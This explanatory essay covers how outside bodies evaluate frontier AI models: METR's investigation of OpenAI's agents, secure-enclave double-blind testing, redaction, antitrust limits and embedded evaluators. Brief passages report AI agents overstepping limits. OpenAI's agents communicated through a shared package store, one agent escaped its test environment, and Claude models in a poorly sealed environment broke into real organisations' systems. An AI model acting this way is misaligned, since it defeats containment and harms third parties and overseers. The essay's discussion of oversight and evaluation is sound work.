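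OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had handled its own investigation. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. In return, METR could say publicly whether the deletions mattered, and it stated that the report noted every omission important to its conclusions.

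A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR was more grateful, but it admitted that some of its decisions about wording were affected by a worry that other companies might not invite investigators if the report was too harsh. Crash investigators don't have this worry, because they don't depend on airlines to invite them back. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything.

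If the developer controls the computers, visiting researchers can't take the model weights, but they can still remember what they saw. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make it harder to find enough evaluators, because few people can do this work, and harder to compare companies, which is part of the work's value. Attackers also target evaluators' own organizations. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year, including the theft of a digital key for using public models, but believes the intruders saw nothing sensitive.

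### A secret test on a secret model

Suppose a panel has 500 secret questions about biological weapons and a developer has an unreleased model. If the panel sends the questions in the usual way, the developer's computers will hold them in readable form, and some may end up in the training data of its next model. If the developer sends the model's weights instead, the panel will have a copy of the model. The risk of questions leaking into training data is realistic, since *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

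A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose software people outside can check. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses keys to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Even the company that owns the data centre can't read it. The test would run like this:

1. The panel and the developer agree on the test and on what will leave the enclave. In this case, both will receive a single overall score.
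2. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud-computing company and loads software that both have been able to inspect. Whoever rents it gets only one extra power, which is to switch it off.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. It signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip has. Each side compares the result with the fingerprint it expected.
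4. If the fingerprints match, the panel sends its questions and the developer sends its weights, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. Each side reviews the program that the other wants to run. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, as long as the enclave confirms that those passages use only approved operations, such as multiplying numbers, and nothing that could send data out.
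6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down. The key to its memory disappears with it.

A single score reveals almost nothing about the weights. A test with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, so a score carries about 9 bits of information, while a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits. But everyone who receives the score learns how much the model knows about biological weapons, and a government might want to keep that from a rival.

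Repeated tests reveal more than a single test. If the panel could submit one question at a time, it would learn which questions the model can answer. Similarly, the developer could submit a model that knows only about anthrax, and its score would show roughly how many questions concern anthrax. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance. They should also record a fingerprint of the weights, so that the panel can later check that the developer released the tested model rather than a less cautious one.

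Scores alone are enough for multiple-choice questions, but longer answers need grading. A second model could grade them inside the enclave, though grading models disagreed with humans about a quarter of the time in the institutes' joint exercise with AI agents. If human experts grade the answers instead, the answers have to leave the enclave, and the panel again holds material that could help someone train an imitation.

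### What the enclave trials achieved

UK AISI and Anthropic tried the idea in 2024, with help from OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used nothing secret. The model was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, and the data was five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. UK AISI could see the model's full design, and Anthropic could read UK AISI's testing code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Each side therefore showed the other more than it would want to in a real test.

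The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested it on prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the trial on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, writing that Google couldn't see the test prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google couldn't see the model's responses either. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves, so the evaluator received full answers as well as scores.

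This is the most encouraging evidence so far that a foreign government's institute can test an American company's model without either side revealing its secrets. But the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small and had been on sale since 2025, and the accounts come from organisations that took part.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge the weak points. An enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against its users. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. Some of its code for running Gemini was also too difficult to open up for inspection. AVERI accepted the test anyway, which was reasonable for a pilot. An institute in Beijing would want an independent company to run the data centre, but it would still depend on chips from Intel and NVIDIA.

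The trial also ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the timing of messages between processors might reveal something about the model's design. Enclaves can also fail in more ordinary ways. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of checking one such system, warns developers never to trust data that the fingerprint doesn't cover.

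Enclaves might eventually support research on a model's internal workings. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave software, describes a demonstration in which researchers ran a UK AISI tool for this kind of research inside an enclave. But such research produces far more data than a score, and detailed recordings of a model's internal activity could reveal a good deal about how it works.

Computing costs are modest, since the encryption slows the processors by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say the main expense is now paying lawyers and engineers to agree on contracts and review code each time.

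### Who may know, and when everyone else finds out

A panel can also protect secrets through rules that limit which members see them. Suppose 5 of its 40 members pass security checks, see the unpublished material and report their conclusions to the other 35. A leak would be less likely because fewer people would see the material, and the export rules on unpublished technology, which depend on citizenship, would apply to 5 people instead of 40.

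The other 35 members then have to trust the group's findings. As with the AI Safety Project, a group without Chinese members would do little to reassure Beijing, but a Chinese member would have the most trouble getting permission to attend. Nuclear inspections use a compromise in which the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes inspectors and a country can reject individual ones. For AI, members who can't see the evidence could at least help choose the cleared group's questions.

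Delaying publication works well for secrets that lose their value over time. People who find flaws in software often wait 90 days before publishing them so that the owner can make repairs. A panel could do the same with flaws in a model's safeguards. It could also wait perhaps six months before describing a training method, since rivals might have caught up on their own by then.

A panel can share some warnings immediately because they can leave out sensitive details. For example, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Within days, a panel could have told every developer to check for the same weakness without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

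Redaction causes more arguments. A source who knows the developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what companies consider crucial secrets can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. A training method that makes a model's written reasoning unreliable, for example, is both a secret and something the reader needs to know. A company could also claim that an embarrassing fact is a trade secret. A statement like METR's about whether the deletions matter is a good safeguard, because it reveals none of the developer's secrets and warns readers if the published version is misleading.

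### Competition law

Antitrust law limits what rival companies can tell each other, even when no government objects to the exchange. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law contains a similar ban. Neither requires a signed contract. If three developers learn at a panel meeting when the others plan to release their models and what they will charge, each has less reason to hurry or to cut its prices. Under EU law, companies can break the ban if one reveals its plans and the others listen without objecting.

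Joint safety research is much easier to defend under antitrust law. A 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. Partners that notify the government of their project also pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages.

An engineer could therefore explain to the panel how an agent escaped from its test environment, but she shouldn't add that repairs will delay her company's next release from March to May. If the panel needs such figures, its staff can collect them separately from each company and publish only totals. An agreement between developers to release models more slowly would be far riskier, because it would directly reduce the number of products customers get. Companies that want to coordinate their pace would be wise to get a government's approval first.

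### What came of the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

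The next dispute was about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources say both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, although Anthropic seemed to have softened its position by the 8th. Anthropic disputed this, telling Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major deletions.

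On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

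OpenAI's relations with evaluators had already suffered that October, when it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the episode could weaken the arrangement. Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees who mention problems in casual conversation, and employees will stop doing so if they think they could be fired for it.

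Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer and publish the result. This would suit an international panel, because evaluators who check whether a company's monitoring covers every agent don't need to know how the company trains those agents. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations will achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings don't influence decisions.

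By the end of November, both companies had agreed to give outsiders access, though Anthropic seems to have kept closer to its promise. Neither had invited an international panel. A foreign member of such a panel would also face an obstacle that an American at METR doesn't, since even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access to its best models for a time in June.

### When the test itself goes wrong

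Giving outsiders access can cause accidents as well as leaks. To find out how well a model can hack, testers often remove the safeguards that would make it refuse, and they rely on a sealed test environment to keep the attacks away from real systems. In tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an outside company's environment wasn't properly sealed, and Claude models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

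Anthropic then halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the company said it had relied too heavily on the environment as a single layer of containment, and it later resumed the tests with new controls. The halt was sensible, but it kept outsiders from measuring those abilities just when people had new reasons to worry about them. A panel that wants to run such tests will need containment at least as good as the developer's, and probably another way to learn about the model while testing is suspended.

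Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help catch a model tampering with its test environment, because the tampering would change the software's fingerprint and halt the test. That may be too hopeful, because the chip takes the fingerprint as the software loads, so the fingerprint might not reflect changes the model makes later.

### Findings that other scientists can't check

All these arrangements exclude most scientists. They can read that a model failed a secret test, but they can't see the questions, repeat the test or check the scoring. Errors in science usually get corrected because an outsider with a different theory repeats the experiment. Five cleared people who have worked together for a year are less likely to notice a wrong assumption they all share.

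Anthropic argues that some evidence would help criminals or competitors if it were public, so trusted reviewers should see it and report their conclusions. METR, an outside body, has done this several times. In March 2026 Anthropic gave it the full text of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discussed the passages left out of the public version. METR found the evidence clearly presented overall but thought more analysis would help in places. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four rival developers shared confidential information with METR, which then told readers whether the deletions mattered, so competitors, at least, can apparently trust the same reviewer.

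Such a reviewer is much better than none, though she can only judge what the developer shows her. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in the documents, two working independently will both miss it about 9% of the time. But adding reviewers won't help find a flaw that isn't in the documents.

Cleared teams can also repeat each other's work. In Singapore AISI (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data. They agreed on how to score the agents but built their test environments separately to find out whether the environment affected the results. Two members of a panel could do the same with an unreleased model. Scientists without access to the model still couldn't repeat the test, but they would know that a second team had repeated it.

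Vouching works least well between rivals. An official in Beijing has no particular reason to believe even a careful American non-profit, and an American developer would probably refuse access to a reviewer he did believe. With an enclave, if he trusted the chips, his own institute could bring its own questions and read the scores itself.
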